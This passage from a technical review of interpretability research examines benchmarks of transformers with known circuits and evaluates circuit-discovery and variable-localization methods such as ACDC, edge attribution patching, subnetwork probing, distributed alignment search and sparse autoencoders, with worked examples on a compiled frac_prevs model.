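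The researchers also made two smaller changes. They reduced the weight of the ordinary error from 1 to 0.4, the same as the strictness loss, because both reward correct answers and the IIT loss is the hardest to minimize. They also averaged IIA over every assigned component, whereas the earlier code checked only one component for each batch of validation inputs.

Gupta and colleagues used the summed loss and the random selection of components for the 69 models they added later. Not all of these models score perfectly, but the lowest IIA is 99.9% and the lowest SIIA is 99.6%.

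The newer labels have also passed a test by other researchers. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* took ten of the newer models and resampled everything outside each model's circuit at once. The circuits gave the same answers as the full models between 97.33% and 100% of the time. The high score is weak evidence for one task, in which the program returns the last element of a sequence and fills the rest with zeros. There, a circuit with three quarters of its connections replaced by others still agreed with the model 90% of the time. On most of the other tasks, the same replacement reduced agreement to around 10% or less.

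The two joint tests aren't comparable, so they don't show whether the new training method was responsible for the improvement. The later test used resampling instead of averages, and it covered different programs, all of which choose between categories.

The same work found that keeping only the edges listed in the benchmark could remove part of what a circuit's components contributed. To reproduce the intended computation, the researchers had to keep every outgoing edge of every component in the circuit, which increased the ten edge lists from between 9 and 30 edges to between 72 and 587. SIIT swaps whole components, so it doesn't control which edges carry a component's output. Many of the extra edges may do nothing, but the training supports the component labels much better than the edge labels.

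Others have used SIIT to produce new test models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* trained networks that share one program but differ in their details, with two to six layers, two to eight heads and streams of 32 to 2,048 dimensions. The training doesn't always succeed. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) kept only 8 of the 30 new cases they tried.

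### Several circuits in one model

Every model in INTERPBENCH performs a single task, but neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. In image classifiers, for example, one neuron may respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to produce polysemantic neurons in models with known circuits by making several circuits share the same MLP layers.

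They wrote programs by hand for four tasks: checking whether the brackets so far are balanced, checking whether there are more left brackets than right ones, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every token that has appeared before. They first trained a separate transformer on each program to check that it could learn the circuit. They then combined several programs into one and trained a single transformer to carry all their circuits. A token at the start of the input identifies the task, and that token is read by an attention head that the other circuits don't need. Each task has its own attention heads, but the tasks share the MLP layers.

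Swaps between tasks could give the program a problem with no defined answer. For example, if the base is a string of letters and the source is a string of brackets, swapping only the part that identifies the task would make the program check whether the letters are balanced. Anders and Garriga-Alonso dealt with this by replacing the unsuitable tokens with random ones from the right task.

The choice of training data mattered too. Random strings of brackets are almost never balanced, so a model can reach about 99% accuracy by always answering "unbalanced". In most of these strings, the running balance both drops below zero and ends at a nonzero value. Correcting only one of these failures through a swap leaves the answer unchanged, which gives IIT no training signal. The researchers therefore included many strings with only one of the two failures.

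They also reviewed the original INTERPBENCH tasks and concluded that some don't work as intended and others are pure memorization. They considered five of the public models the most robust, including frac_prevs and pair_balance. Those two also lost the most accuracy when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations outside the circuit with their averages. Half of the main models have circuits so simple that passing the joint test is weak evidence about larger circuits.

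Anders and Garriga-Alonso released the shared-MLP models but ran out of time to test whether their neurons are polysemantic. The tasks could share a layer but use separate neurons if the layer has enough of them. The labels assign variables to the MLP layer as a whole, so they don't show whether the tasks share neurons.

The researchers had hoped to test sparse autoencoders on these models, but they point out that a failure would be hard to interpret. If an autoencoder didn't find the expected variables, it might have missed them, or SIIT might not have put them there in the intended form.

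## Tests of circuit discovery

Circuit-discovery methods compare a model's activations on a normal (clean) input with a second set, usually from a corrupted input such as another sentence or a shuffled list. They differ in how they find the edges that matter. ACDC deletes edges and measures the change in the output. Subnetwork probing learns which parts of the model to keep, and edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of each deletion.

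### How each method decides

ACDC starts with the model's whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries deleting the incoming edges one at a time, feeding the node the corrupted version of whatever that edge carries. Let G be the full model, H what remains of the graph, and D a measure of how much their outputs differ. ACDC deletes edge *e* for good if

D(G, H without *e*) − D(G, H) < τ

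where τ is the threshold that the researcher chooses. For language models, D is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For compiled models, Conmy and colleagues used the squared distance between the lists of outputs.

We can run ACDC by hand on the compiled frac_prevs model, using the input x, a, c, x, a threshold of 0.05, and zeros in place of the values carried by deleted edges. At the output node, ACDC keeps the edge from attention 2 because deleting it turns every output into 0 and raises the mean squared error to about 0.40. It removes the other four incoming edges because deleting them changes nothing. At attention 2, it keeps the edge from MLP 1 because deleting it also turns every output into 0, and it keeps the edge from the embedding because deleting that one turns every output into 2/5, an error of about 0.10. At MLP 1, it keeps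 the edge from the embedding. ACDC deletes the rest and returns exactly the four true edges.

Each decision depends on the deletions before it, so ACDC must test edges one at a time. On GPT-2 small, one run took eight minutes on a fast GPU, but runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. On one task, the order in which ACDC tested edges also affected the result.

Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, gives every component a mask value *z* between 0 and 1. In the version that Conmy and colleagues adapted for finding circuits, the model runs on a blend of two activations:

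*z* × (clean activation) + (1 − *z*) × (corrupted activation)

Gradient descent adjusts all the mask values together to minimize the output error plus a penalty for each component kept. A heavier penalty gives a smaller circuit. At the end, the method rounds every *z* to 0 or 1. Edgewise subnetwork probing works the same way but has a mask for each edge. *Finding Transformer Circuits With Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) presents Edge Pruning, which also learns masks for edges.

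Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, avoids a separate run for each edge. Let *m* be what an edge carries on the clean input, *m′* what it carries on the corrupted one, and *g* the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving node's input. EAP estimates the effect of deleting the edge as

(*m′* − *m*) · *g*

EAP needs only two forward runs and one backward run per pair of inputs to score every edge in the model, but it assumes that the loss changes linearly as *m* moves to *m′*.

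This assumption fails in the model with two redundant heads, where an MLP computes 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*). When both heads write a 1, the input to the ReLU is −1, where the function is flat. The gradient is therefore zero, and both heads get a score of 0. Conmy and colleagues saw this with HISP (head importance score for pruning), an older method that scores whole components by essentially the same formula. HISP recovered neither head, while ACDC and subnetwork probing each recovered one.

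EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted runs. Suppose we move both heads from 1 to 0 together. The slope is 0 over the first half of the path, where *x* + *y* is above 1, and the slope with respect to each head is 1 over the second half. The average is 1/2, so each head gets credit for half of the total change and both appear in the circuit. Versions of EAP-IG differ in whether they interpolate the input embeddings, the activations or the edge masks, so not all would follow this path.

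### Zero ablation on compiled models

In 2023, Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two compiled models, frac_prevs and a three-layer program that reverses a list. With zero ablation it found both circuits exactly, all 10 edges of the first and all 15 of the second, for an AUROC of 1. With activations from corrupted inputs, its scores fell to 0.679 and 0.200. The opposite happened on language models, where zero ablation lowered the scores:

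| Task | Model | ACDC, corrupted | ACDC, zeros | Subnetwork probing, corrupted | Subnetwork probing, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| frac_prevs | compiled | 0.679 | 1.000 | 0.525 | 0.829 |
| Reverse a list | compiled | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.193 | 0.801 |
| Complete Python documentation | small language model | 0.982 | 0.906 | 0.937 | 0.428 |
| Name a later year | GPT-2 small | 0.853 | 0.701 | 0.806 | 0.163 |
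| Identify the indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.869 | 0.539 | 0.823 | 0.486 |

Zero ablation suits compiled models because their unused components output exactly zero. Replacing zero with zero changes nothing, so ACDC can delete those edges at any positive threshold. Deleting an edge that carries only variables the receiving node doesn't use also has no effect. Most of the remaining edges are true edges, and deleting one changes the output on at least some inputs. The perfect scores therefore confirm that ACDC works as designed, but they don't show that it could find a circuit among active components.

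Corrupted inputs are a worse fit because some true edges, like the one that carries positions in frac_prevs, carry the same thing on every input. In the reversal program, if all the test lists are equally long, ACDC can delete the edges that carry the list's length without raising the error. This may explain some of the low scores on that task, though Conmy and colleagues had already randomized the position codes to avoid a similar problem. (Their text credits ACDC with the best result on the reversal task under corrupted inputs, but their table puts HISP well ahead, at 0.577 to 0.200.)

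In language models, zero ablation can remove constants that later components need. But scoring against the reference circuits may also favor corrupted inputs. The researchers who identified those circuits used mean ablation or activations from other inputs, so a similar method is more likely to recover the same circuits. The compiled models don't have this problem, since their labels come from the program.

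ACDC's results also depend on the measure of error. When ACDC minimized KL divergence, it scored 0.853 on the task about years and 0.869 on indirect objects. When it used the measures the circuits' discoverers had used, such as the logit difference, its scores fell to 0.461 and 0.589. Some heads in GPT-2 small make the right answer less likely, so deleting them improves the logit difference and ACDC discards them, even though they are part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness scores also vary with how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

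Conmy and colleagues also tested the methods on a model that should contain no circuit to find. They shuffled the weights of a small language model that could continue repeated sequences, which destroyed the ability while keeping the typical size of the activations. They then used each method to search for a subgraph that reproduced the original model's behavior. All the methods did much better on the intact model, but HISP and subnetwork probing, especially with zero ablation, also had some success on the shuffled one. This suggests that they are more prone than ACDC to finding circuits that don't exist.

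Bhaskar and colleagues later reported that Edge Pruning perfectly recovered the ground-truth circuits of two models compiled with Tracr. This is a useful check on a new method, but it can't show whether Edge Pruning is better than ACDC, which had already achieved a perfect score on two such models.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* used hard-coded circuits to check statistical tests of circuits rather than methods for discovering them. The tests check whether a circuit preserves the model's behavior, whether that behavior is absent from the rest of the model, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. Of six published circuits, the hard-coded ones met these standards, while those that people had found in trained models met them to varying degrees. If the tests had rejected the hard-coded circuits, which are correct by construction, the failure of a circuit from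 a trained model would have meant little. Accepting them is still only a minimum requirement for the tests, because compiled circuits are about as clean as circuits can be.

### Five methods on 16 trained models

The models in INTERPBENCH are harder cases because the components outside their circuits can write nonzero values. In all but five tasks, ACDC scored at least as high on the compiled model as on the model trained to carry the same circuit.

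Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on the 16 main models, computing an AUROC for each method on each model. They varied the threshold for ACDC and the size of the penalty for subnetwork probing, and they ran EAP-IG with ten interpolation points. ACDC came out ahead of three of the other methods:

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
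| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

The effect size is the chance that a randomly chosen ACDC score is higher than a randomly chosen score of the other method, counting a tie as half. A value of 0.5 means neither method tends to score higher, and Gupta and colleagues follow a convention that counts anything above 0.71 as large. ACDC's advantages over EAP and node-level probing are therefore large, and its advantage over edge-level probing is tiny.

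The p-value of 0.028 for edge-level probing looks too small for an effect size of 0.54. The paper names the Mann–Whitney U test, which treats the two sets of scores as independent. With 16 scores in each set, that test would give a p-value of about 0.7. The published values look more like those of a paired test, which compares two methods model by model. The value for node-level probing, 0.000427, equals 14/2¹⁵, and an exact paired signed-rank test on 16 models produces multiples of 1/2¹⁵. A paired test makes sense because every method ran on the same models. If the test was paired, ACDC could be slightly but consistently ahead of edge-level probing. However, 0.028 would not be significant after a standard correction for the ten comparisons among five methods.

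Gupta and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC on these tasks because they found no significant difference. With only 16 models, though, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

The benchmark may exaggerate ACDC's lead over node-level probing because it converts nodes into edges, which can penalize a method that gets every node right. Edge-level probing doesn't need this conversion, and it came much closer to ACDC. The earlier tests by Conmy and colleagues, which included trained language models, found no clear winner between ACDC and node-level probing.

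EAP's poor result is more surprising, given that Syed and colleagues had titled their paper *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their models, possibly because they had trained the models until every intervention gave the right result. When a classifier is almost certain of the right answer, its loss is close to zero, and small changes to its activations barely affect the loss. EAP measures the gradient at this point. EAP-IG also measures it at points between the original input and the corrupted one, where the model is less certain, which could be why its results were not affected.

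This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If all the gradients shrank by the same factor, the ranking of the edges would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. Small gradients can hurt EAP only if they shrink unevenly or get lost in numerical noise. Subnetwork probing also relies on gradients, yet its edge-level version did well. If the training procedure is the cause, EAP's low score is partly due to these particular models, and EAP could do better on a language model whose predictions are less confident.

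ACDC did worse than every method except EAP on case 33, a program that checks whether each token's length is odd or even. Gupta and colleagues left the reason for future work. The circuit's small size may be partly responsible, since losing one of its few true edges lowers the score substantially.

### A network that learns from known circuits

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark, includes only one model with a known circuit. The rest are ordinary language models, and it scores circuits in them by how well they preserve the model's behavior, at ten sizes from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. In its own comparison, attribution methods and learned masks were best at locating circuits.

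Tan and colleagues combined this procedure with the models in INTERPBENCH to test a different kind of method. ACDC, EAP and the others analyze each model from scratch. With enough labeled circuits, one could instead train a network to recognize circuit edges and apply it to new models.

They used a graph network, a neural network whose input is a graph. In the version they selected, each edge of the transformer becomes a node in a new graph, and two nodes are connected if information can flow along one edge and then the other. The network receives six vectors for each edge, including the sending component's clean and corrupted activations, what the edge carries in each case, and gradients at both ends. Neighboring nodes exchange information through message passing. The network then combines its results across positions and inputs and gives each edge a score for belonging to the circuit.

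Message passing is used to account for interactions between edges. Tan and colleagues define the interaction between two edges as the effect of replacing both, minus the sum of the effects of replacing each alone. In the model with two redundant heads, removing either head alone has an effect of 0 and removing both lowers the output by 1, so the interaction is −1. A method that considers each edge in isolation would miss this interaction.

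INTERPBENCH's 86 models provide far fewer than 86 independent tests of circuit discovery, because many of them have the same circuits. Tan and colleagues considered 84 of the models, all based on programs. After the researchers merged each head's query, key and value, 48 of these models duplicated the circuits of eight others. Many of the programs, such as those that double or square each element, need only a single MLP. One of the released models was also defective.

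To add variety, they applied SIIT to 30 more programs from Thurnherr and Scheurer's collection. After training, they reloaded each model and checked whether it reproduced its program's behavior on new inputs. Twenty-one models failed, and one program didn't compile within the time limit, which left eight.

They then grouped models with similar programs or equivalent circuits and kept each group together, so that the network couldn't score well by memorizing a circuit. This left 25 models in seven groups for training and 16 models, all from different groups, for testing. The test models were also larger, with up to 1,520 edges, compared with at most 262 in training. The researchers used only the training models to choose among 46 versions of the method, each with 18 possible settings.

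The chosen network reached a median AUROC of 0.946 on the 16 test models, compared with 0.926 without message passing. That gain is small, given that repeated training runs typically varied by about 0.014. In one of the four designs that used the same kind of graph, message passing made no difference to the median. Two other methods had higher medians than the network. EAP-IG had the highest, followed by an adaptation of PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph networks, at 0.950. PGExplainer trains a small network on each model separately to find edges that preserve the output, without learning from labeled circuits.

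The ranking changed when Tan and colleagues drew the ROC curves using every available threshold instead of the ten circuit sizes in their main results, which follow *MIB*. Those ten sizes are coarse for models this small, because in a graph of 110 edges the three smallest each allow less than one edge. With every threshold included, ACDC had the highest median, at 0.979, just ahead of EAP-IG at 0.975, and PGExplainer dropped to 0.887. The selection procedure also picked a different graph network, which scored 0.945 with message passing and 0.858 without it.

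The ROC curves for ACDC and subnetwork probing have at most 16 points plus the two endpoints, while those for the other methods have one point for every distinct score. Neither way of drawing the curve is clearly right, so a lead of a few hundredths in AUROC is weak evidence that one method is better than another.

EAP also did much better here than in the first comparison. Its median across all thresholds was 0.960, compared with 0.855 for edge-level probing. On the 16 models of Gupta and colleagues, edge-level probing had scored far higher than EAP. The cause of this reversal is unclear because the two studies used different sets of models and built the curves differently. ACDC and EAP-IG did well in both studies.

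### High scores with many wrong edges

Most of the edges in these models are easy to rule out, so a method can have an AUROC above 0.9 without coming close to finding the true circuit. In the median test model, only 5.7% of the edges belong to the circuit. Tan and colleagues therefore also limited each method to a circuit no larger than the true one. Precision is the share of the returned edges that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's edges that were returned. The last column measures how far the circuits' behavior is from the full model's, averaged over the ten sizes, where 0 is a perfect match.

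| Method | Median AUROC, all thresholds | Median precision | Median recall | Mean gap in behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP-IG | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| EAP | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| Graph network | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| PGExplainer | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.105 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
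| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |

(The graph network's AUROC comes from the version selected for that way of scoring, and its other figures come from the version selected for the ten sizes.)

All the methods do far better than picking edges at random, which would give a precision of about 0.06. But even with ACDC, which has the highest precision, about three in ten of the edges it picks are typically wrong, and it misses more than four in ten of the true ones. A diagram of an unfamiliar model drawn using ACDC would therefore contain many mistakes, even though ACDC's AUROC is close to 1.

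How well a circuit preserves behavior is a poor measure of whether its edges are true. Edge-level subnetwork probing preserves behavior almost as well as ACDC, although only half of its edges are true. About the same share of the graph network's edges are true, but its circuits preserve behavior worst of all. The results differ because subnetwork probing optimizes behavior directly, while the graph network learns to match labels. On an ordinary language model, where researchers can measure only behavior, edge-level probing would look far better than the graph network.

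Some of the apparent mistakes may be errors in the benchmark's edge labels, which SIIT supports less well than the component labels. When ACDC returns an edge that the benchmark doesn't list, the model may still be using it.

The graph network is especially vulnerable to this problem because the same kind of labels are used to train and score it. If the labels consistently leave out a certain type of edge, the network can learn to leave it out too and score higher. Grouping similar models doesn't prevent this, since all the labels come from the same procedure. Tan and colleagues haven't yet tried the network on ordinary language models, and they limit their conclusions to models with built-in circuits.

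## Tests of methods that locate a program's variables

Circuit discovery identifies which components matter, but not what information they carry. For example, a method can correctly include MLP 1 in the frac_prevs circuit without showing whether the layer marks the tokens that are "x" or computes something else. Researchers use three main kinds of method to find where a network stores a variable. They train probes to read the variable from the activations. In causal-abstraction tests, they change the activations and compare the effect with the one expected from the program. They also use sparse autoencoders to split the activations into directions, then look for one that matches the variable.

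### Reading a variable with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as input. For an activation vector *h*, it computes *w* · *h* + *b* and outputs "yes" if the result is positive. Researchers train *w* and *b* on examples from one layer, then use the probe's accuracy on new examples to measure how well that layer represents a variable.

In the compiled frac_prevs model, a probe can read `is_x` from the embedding, before MLP 1 has computed it. The embedding dimension for the token "x" holds 1 at every "x" and 0 everywhere else, so a probe that gives this dimension a weight of 1, ignores the others and sets *b* to −1/2 is always right. Probing later layers doesn't narrow down the location of `is_x`, because the token dimensions stay in the residual stream to the end and the probe can score 100% after every layer.

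Probes can also find variables that the program doesn't have. Because the tokens are one-hot, a linear probe can read any yes/no property of a token by giving a positive weight to each token that has the property. The tokens a, b, c and x have 14 such properties, not counting the two that are the same for every token. Two of the 14 are `is_x` and its opposite. The program doesn't use the other 12, but a probe can score 100% on each of them.

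Probing what each component adds to the stream gives a better answer. Attention 1 adds nothing, so a probe on its output can do no better than guessing. MLP 1 adds only `is_x`, so a probe on its output can recover `is_x` perfectly. Attention 2 adds the fraction, which isn't enough to determine `is_x`. For example, on x, a, c, x the fraction is 1/2 at both the "a" and the final "x". This approach works well here because each compiled component writes only its own variable. In a trained network, a component might also copy information about the token, so a probe could succeed on the output of a component that doesn't compute `is_x`.

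A probe's accuracy is only a proxy for what a layer represents. Lindner and colleagues therefore proposed using compiled models to learn what probe results mean, but they did not run the experiment.

### Swapping the variable

Interchange interventions can distinguish information that the model uses from information that is merely present. In this example, the base input is x, a, c, x and the source input is a, a, c, x. Only the first token differs, so `is_x` is 1, 0, 0, 1 on the base and 0, 0, 0, 1 on the source. Replacing the base's `is_x` with the source's changes the program's output from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 0, 0, 1/4. The table shows the effect of swapping different parts of the compiled model's residual stream.

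| What we swap | Can a linear probe read `is_x` from it? | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Token dimensions, before MLP 1 | yes | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| `is_x` dimension, before MLP 1 | no, it is still empty | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Token dimensions, after MLP 1 | yes | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| `is_x` dimension, after MLP 1 | yes | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| `is_x` dimension, after attention 2 | yes | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

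After MLP 1, a probe can still read `is_x` from the token dimensions, but swapping those dimensions has no effect because attention 2 reads the `is_x` dimension instead. The probe shows that the information is available at that point, but not whether the rest of the model depends on it, which the swap tests.

A successful swap doesn't show where the model computes the variable. Swapping the token dimensions before MLP 1 gives the right output for every pair of inputs of the same length, because MLP 1 then computes `is_x` from the new tokens. The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 100% both there and at the `is_x` dimension after MLP 1. To see that MLP 1 computes the variable, we have to notice that the token dimensions affect the output when swapped before this layer but not after it.

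*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the same point in general terms: even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, we may not know where the network represents each variable. A stricter form of causal abstraction also requires an alignment, which divides the network's variables into one block for each of the algorithm's variables and one for the rest.

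Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping activations that should be interchangeable if the hypothesis is right. For example, if MLP 1 encodes only whether a token is "x", its outputs for "a" and "c" should be interchangeable. They are, since both are 0. If MLP 1 instead encoded whether the token is a vowel, its outputs for "c" and "x" should be interchangeable, but swapping them changes the fraction.

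Causal scrubbing doesn't catch a hypothesis that is too detailed. If we claim that MLP 1 encodes the exact token, the test swaps its outputs only between identical tokens, so nothing changes and the claim passes. But the compiled model's program shows that the claim is wrong, because MLP 1 writes the same value for "a", "b" and "c". Lindner and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues as evidence that a published explanation of how transformers learn from context needed changes, even for small attention-only models.

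### Searching for the right direction

The swaps above used the compiler's labels to choose which dimensions to change, but in a trained network a variable could lie along any direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) presents distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to search for the variable's location. DAS leaves the network unchanged, whereas interchange intervention training (IIT) chooses a location for the variable and trains the network to use it.

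The researcher chooses a layer and a number of directions, *k*. DAS then learns *k* perpendicular directions u₁, …, u_k, each of length 1, and replaces the base activation with

h_base + Σᵢ (uᵢ · (h_source − h_base)) uᵢ

This copies the source's values along the chosen directions and leaves the perpendicular components unchanged. *MIB* defines the loss by comparing the network's output after this swap with the algorithm's output after the corresponding swap. Training adjusts the directions to bring the two outputs closer, and IIA on new pairs of inputs measures how well the trained directions work.

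The rotated frac_prevs model, where `is_x` lies equally along two dimensions, shows why searching for directions is useful. After MLP 1, swapping either dimension alone moves `is_x` only halfway to its new value and also disturbs the output. Swapping along the diagonal between them changes `is_x` completely without changing the output dimension. DAS would pass this test if it found the diagonal.

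*Finding Alignments* also tried a brute-force search, which slides a window along the neurons and keeps the best-scoring position. Trying every set of neurons would take too long in a large network, and a search over whole neurons can't isolate a direction that combines several neurons.

### Two programs that detect "ab"

In *Same Function, Different Mechanism*, Lžičař (2026) tested whether an intervention could pick out the right pair of directions in compiled models. He wrote two RASP programs that check whether the previous token is "a" and the current token is "b". One applies a single joint rule, while the other computes "previous is a" and "current is b" separately and then combines them. The compiled models gave identical answers at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of one to four tokens made from "a" and "b".

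Lžičař examined four intermediate steps, one in the first model and three in the second. At each step, the compiler stores a variable in two known directions of the residual stream. He compared this pair with every wrong pair of the compiler's named directions and with 500 random pairs.

For each pair u₁ and u₂, he rescaled the component's output *h* along the two directions independently:

h + α₁(h · u₁)u₁ + α₂(h · u₂)u₂

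Setting both α₁ and α₂ to −1 removes the pair completely. Removing the compiler's pair changed the model's answer at 17 of the 98 positions, and he tested how well each candidate predicted the resulting change in the logits. For each candidate, he calculated how small rescalings affect the logits. He then fitted α₁ and α₂ to match the change on three quarters of the sequences and measured the error on the rest. An error of 0 is a perfect prediction, and an error of 1 is no better than predicting no change.

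| Intermediate step | Compiler's pair | Best wrong named pair | Best of 500 random pairs | Median random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rule: previous token | 0 | 0.691 | 0.057 | 0.601 |
| Separate rules: previous token | 0 | 0.691 | 0.030 | 0.606 |
| Separate rules: current is b | about 0 | 0.674 | 0.058 | 0.674 |
| Separate rules: previous is a | about 0 | 0.691 | 0.009 | 0.586 |

The compiler's pair did best in every comparison, but it had an advantage because the target was the effect of removing that same pair. Lžičař acknowledges that the target uses information from the compiler. The results for the other pairs are more informative. The named pairs were all far off, but the best random pair for "previous is a" had an error below 1%. In a noisy trained network, such a pair could easily be mistaken for the right one. Comparing the right answer only with other named variables would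 therefore make the test look more discriminating than it is.

At the final step of each program, all 500 random pairs of directions did as well as the compiler's pair. This is probably because the final variable has only two values, so the two adjustable numbers can match both effects with almost any pair.

The results also depended on the kind of intervention. When Lžičař allowed the two directions to mix freely, at least 99.8% of the random choices tied with the compiler's pair in three of the four intermediate steps. The compiler's pair remained distinguishable only for "current is b". With free mixing, the result depends only on the plane the two directions span, so the test can no longer identify the individual directions.

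These comparisons show that an intervention can reject many wrong locations once a researcher has a list of candidates. They don't test whether a method can find the right location by itself. Each comparison was also within a single program, so the experiment didn't test whether someone could tell which of the two programs a model runs. Lžičař makes no claim about discovering circuits in trained networks.

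### Maps that can fit almost any algorithm

DAS rotates the activations before swapping some of their coordinates. The definition of causal abstraction also permits more flexible maps if they are reversible, so a researcher can instead pass the activations through a reversible neural network, swap some of its outputs and convert them back. This could reveal variables that a network doesn't store along straight directions, but it can also find variables that the network doesn't use.

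Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, with no limit on the map's complexity, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it, given these assumptions:

- There are countably many possible inputs.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activation that would produce it.
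- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The map itself can infer the input from the activations, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and set an activation that makes the network produce that output. In that case, a perfect IIA is weak evidence of how the network normally computes its answer.

The experiments show that gradient descent can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues used the indirect-object task and an algorithm with one intermediate variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a flexible map, IIA reached 100% on randomly initialised language models, which can't do the task. A model with 410 million parameters began to learn the task only at around training step 3,000, but IIA with an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training.

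With linear maps, IIA followed the model's accuracy more closely but was sometimes higher. Sutter and colleagues take this to mean that even linear maps may partly learn the task themselves.

Testing a map on unfamiliar inputs can help detect memorization. When the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training data, the flexible map's IIA was low. For frac_prevs, we could train a map without the token "b" and test it on inputs that contain "b", where the true `is_x` direction would still work. Failing this test would be good evidence that a map had memorized its training examples, though passing it wouldn't prove that the map was right.

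Another response is to allow only maps that match how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained language model is known to store a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and recommend linear maps only when researchers have reason to expect linear storage.

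Tracr stores every variable as a number or a one-hot vector, so we have reason to look for variables in compiled models with linear methods. But we can't use compiled models to test whether those methods would miss a variable that a trained network stores in some other way.

### False variables from linear maps

Restricting the search to linear maps doesn't completely solve the problem. We can see this in frac_prevs, where the dimension for the token "a" has no effect after MLP 1. Let *t* be the value in this dimension and *s* the value in the `is_x` dimension, and define new coordinates:

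z₁ = t
z₂ = s − t

This map is linear and reversible, because *t* = z₁ and *s* = z₁ + z₂. With b, b, b, b as the base and a, b, b, b as the source, swapping only z₁ changes it from 0 to 1 at the first position, while z₂ stays at 0. Converting back gives *s* = 1, so attention 2 treats the first token as an "x". The output changes from 0, 0, 0, 0 to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, as if the model were computing the fraction of tokens that are "a". Without a swap, the model outputs 0, 0, 0, 0 on a, b, b, b.

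The map has connected a dimension that distinguishes "a" from other tokens to a dimension that controls the output, although the model doesn't connect them. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that linear maps can produce one whenever a network has two suitable directions and the inputs are separated clearly enough. Rotations are more restricted. In our example, swapping along a direction halfway between the two dimensions raises *s* only to 1/2, and no other angle does better. They prove a similar result for rotations, but under stricter conditions.

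The researchers found parasite features in real language models. In Pythia-1b, their maps could make a verb singular or plural depending on the gender of the sentence's subject, a rule that English doesn't have. They rotated the activations and then applied a linear map to just two of the rotated coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than standard DAS.

Sutter and colleagues' other example is harder to recognize as false. When a model adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable for whether to carry a one. *MIB* had proposed this variable for Llama 3.1 8B, but rotations couldn't find it. With the more flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues could swap in "no carry" and change the answer from 91 to 81, as expected if the model used a carry variable.

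Further checks suggested that the model doesn't use this feature for addition. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the one that changed the answer. Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other parts of the model could have compensated. The researchers could also use the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10.

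Researchers disagree on when such a feature should count as false. Makelov and colleagues argued that a swap is misleading if it uses a direction that later layers ignore. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation can lie partly along such a direction, so using one isn't necessarily a mistake. Sutter and colleagues focus on whether the two directions are causally unrelated in the model, but they acknowledge that this is hard to define.

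In a compiled model, we know which dimensions each layer reads, so we could check whether tests like these reject false features and keep genuine ones. But some cases would still be debatable. If we use the dimension for "x" instead of "a" in the map above, every swap gives the result the program predicts for `is_x`. The map corresponds to the right variable, but it reads that variable from a dimension the model no longer uses.

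### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders are trained to rebuild activations from a set of directions, usually with a penalty on the total strength of the directions used. The training doesn't target any particular variable. Gupta and colleagues suggest testing autoencoders on networks with known circuits, where they should recover the values of the circuit's variables.

In frac_prevs, it isn't obvious which directions an autoencoder should find. After MLP 1, every "x" has a 1 in both its token dimension and the `is_x` dimension. An autoencoder with a separate direction for each would need a total strength of 2. A single diagonal direction can rebuild both with a strength of √2 (about 1.41), so the penalty favors combining them. Swapping along the diagonal would have the same effect as swapping `is_x`, so the autoencoder would get full marks on a swapping test. It would score lower on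 a test that compares directions, because the cosine similarity between the diagonal and the `is_x` dimension is only 0.71.

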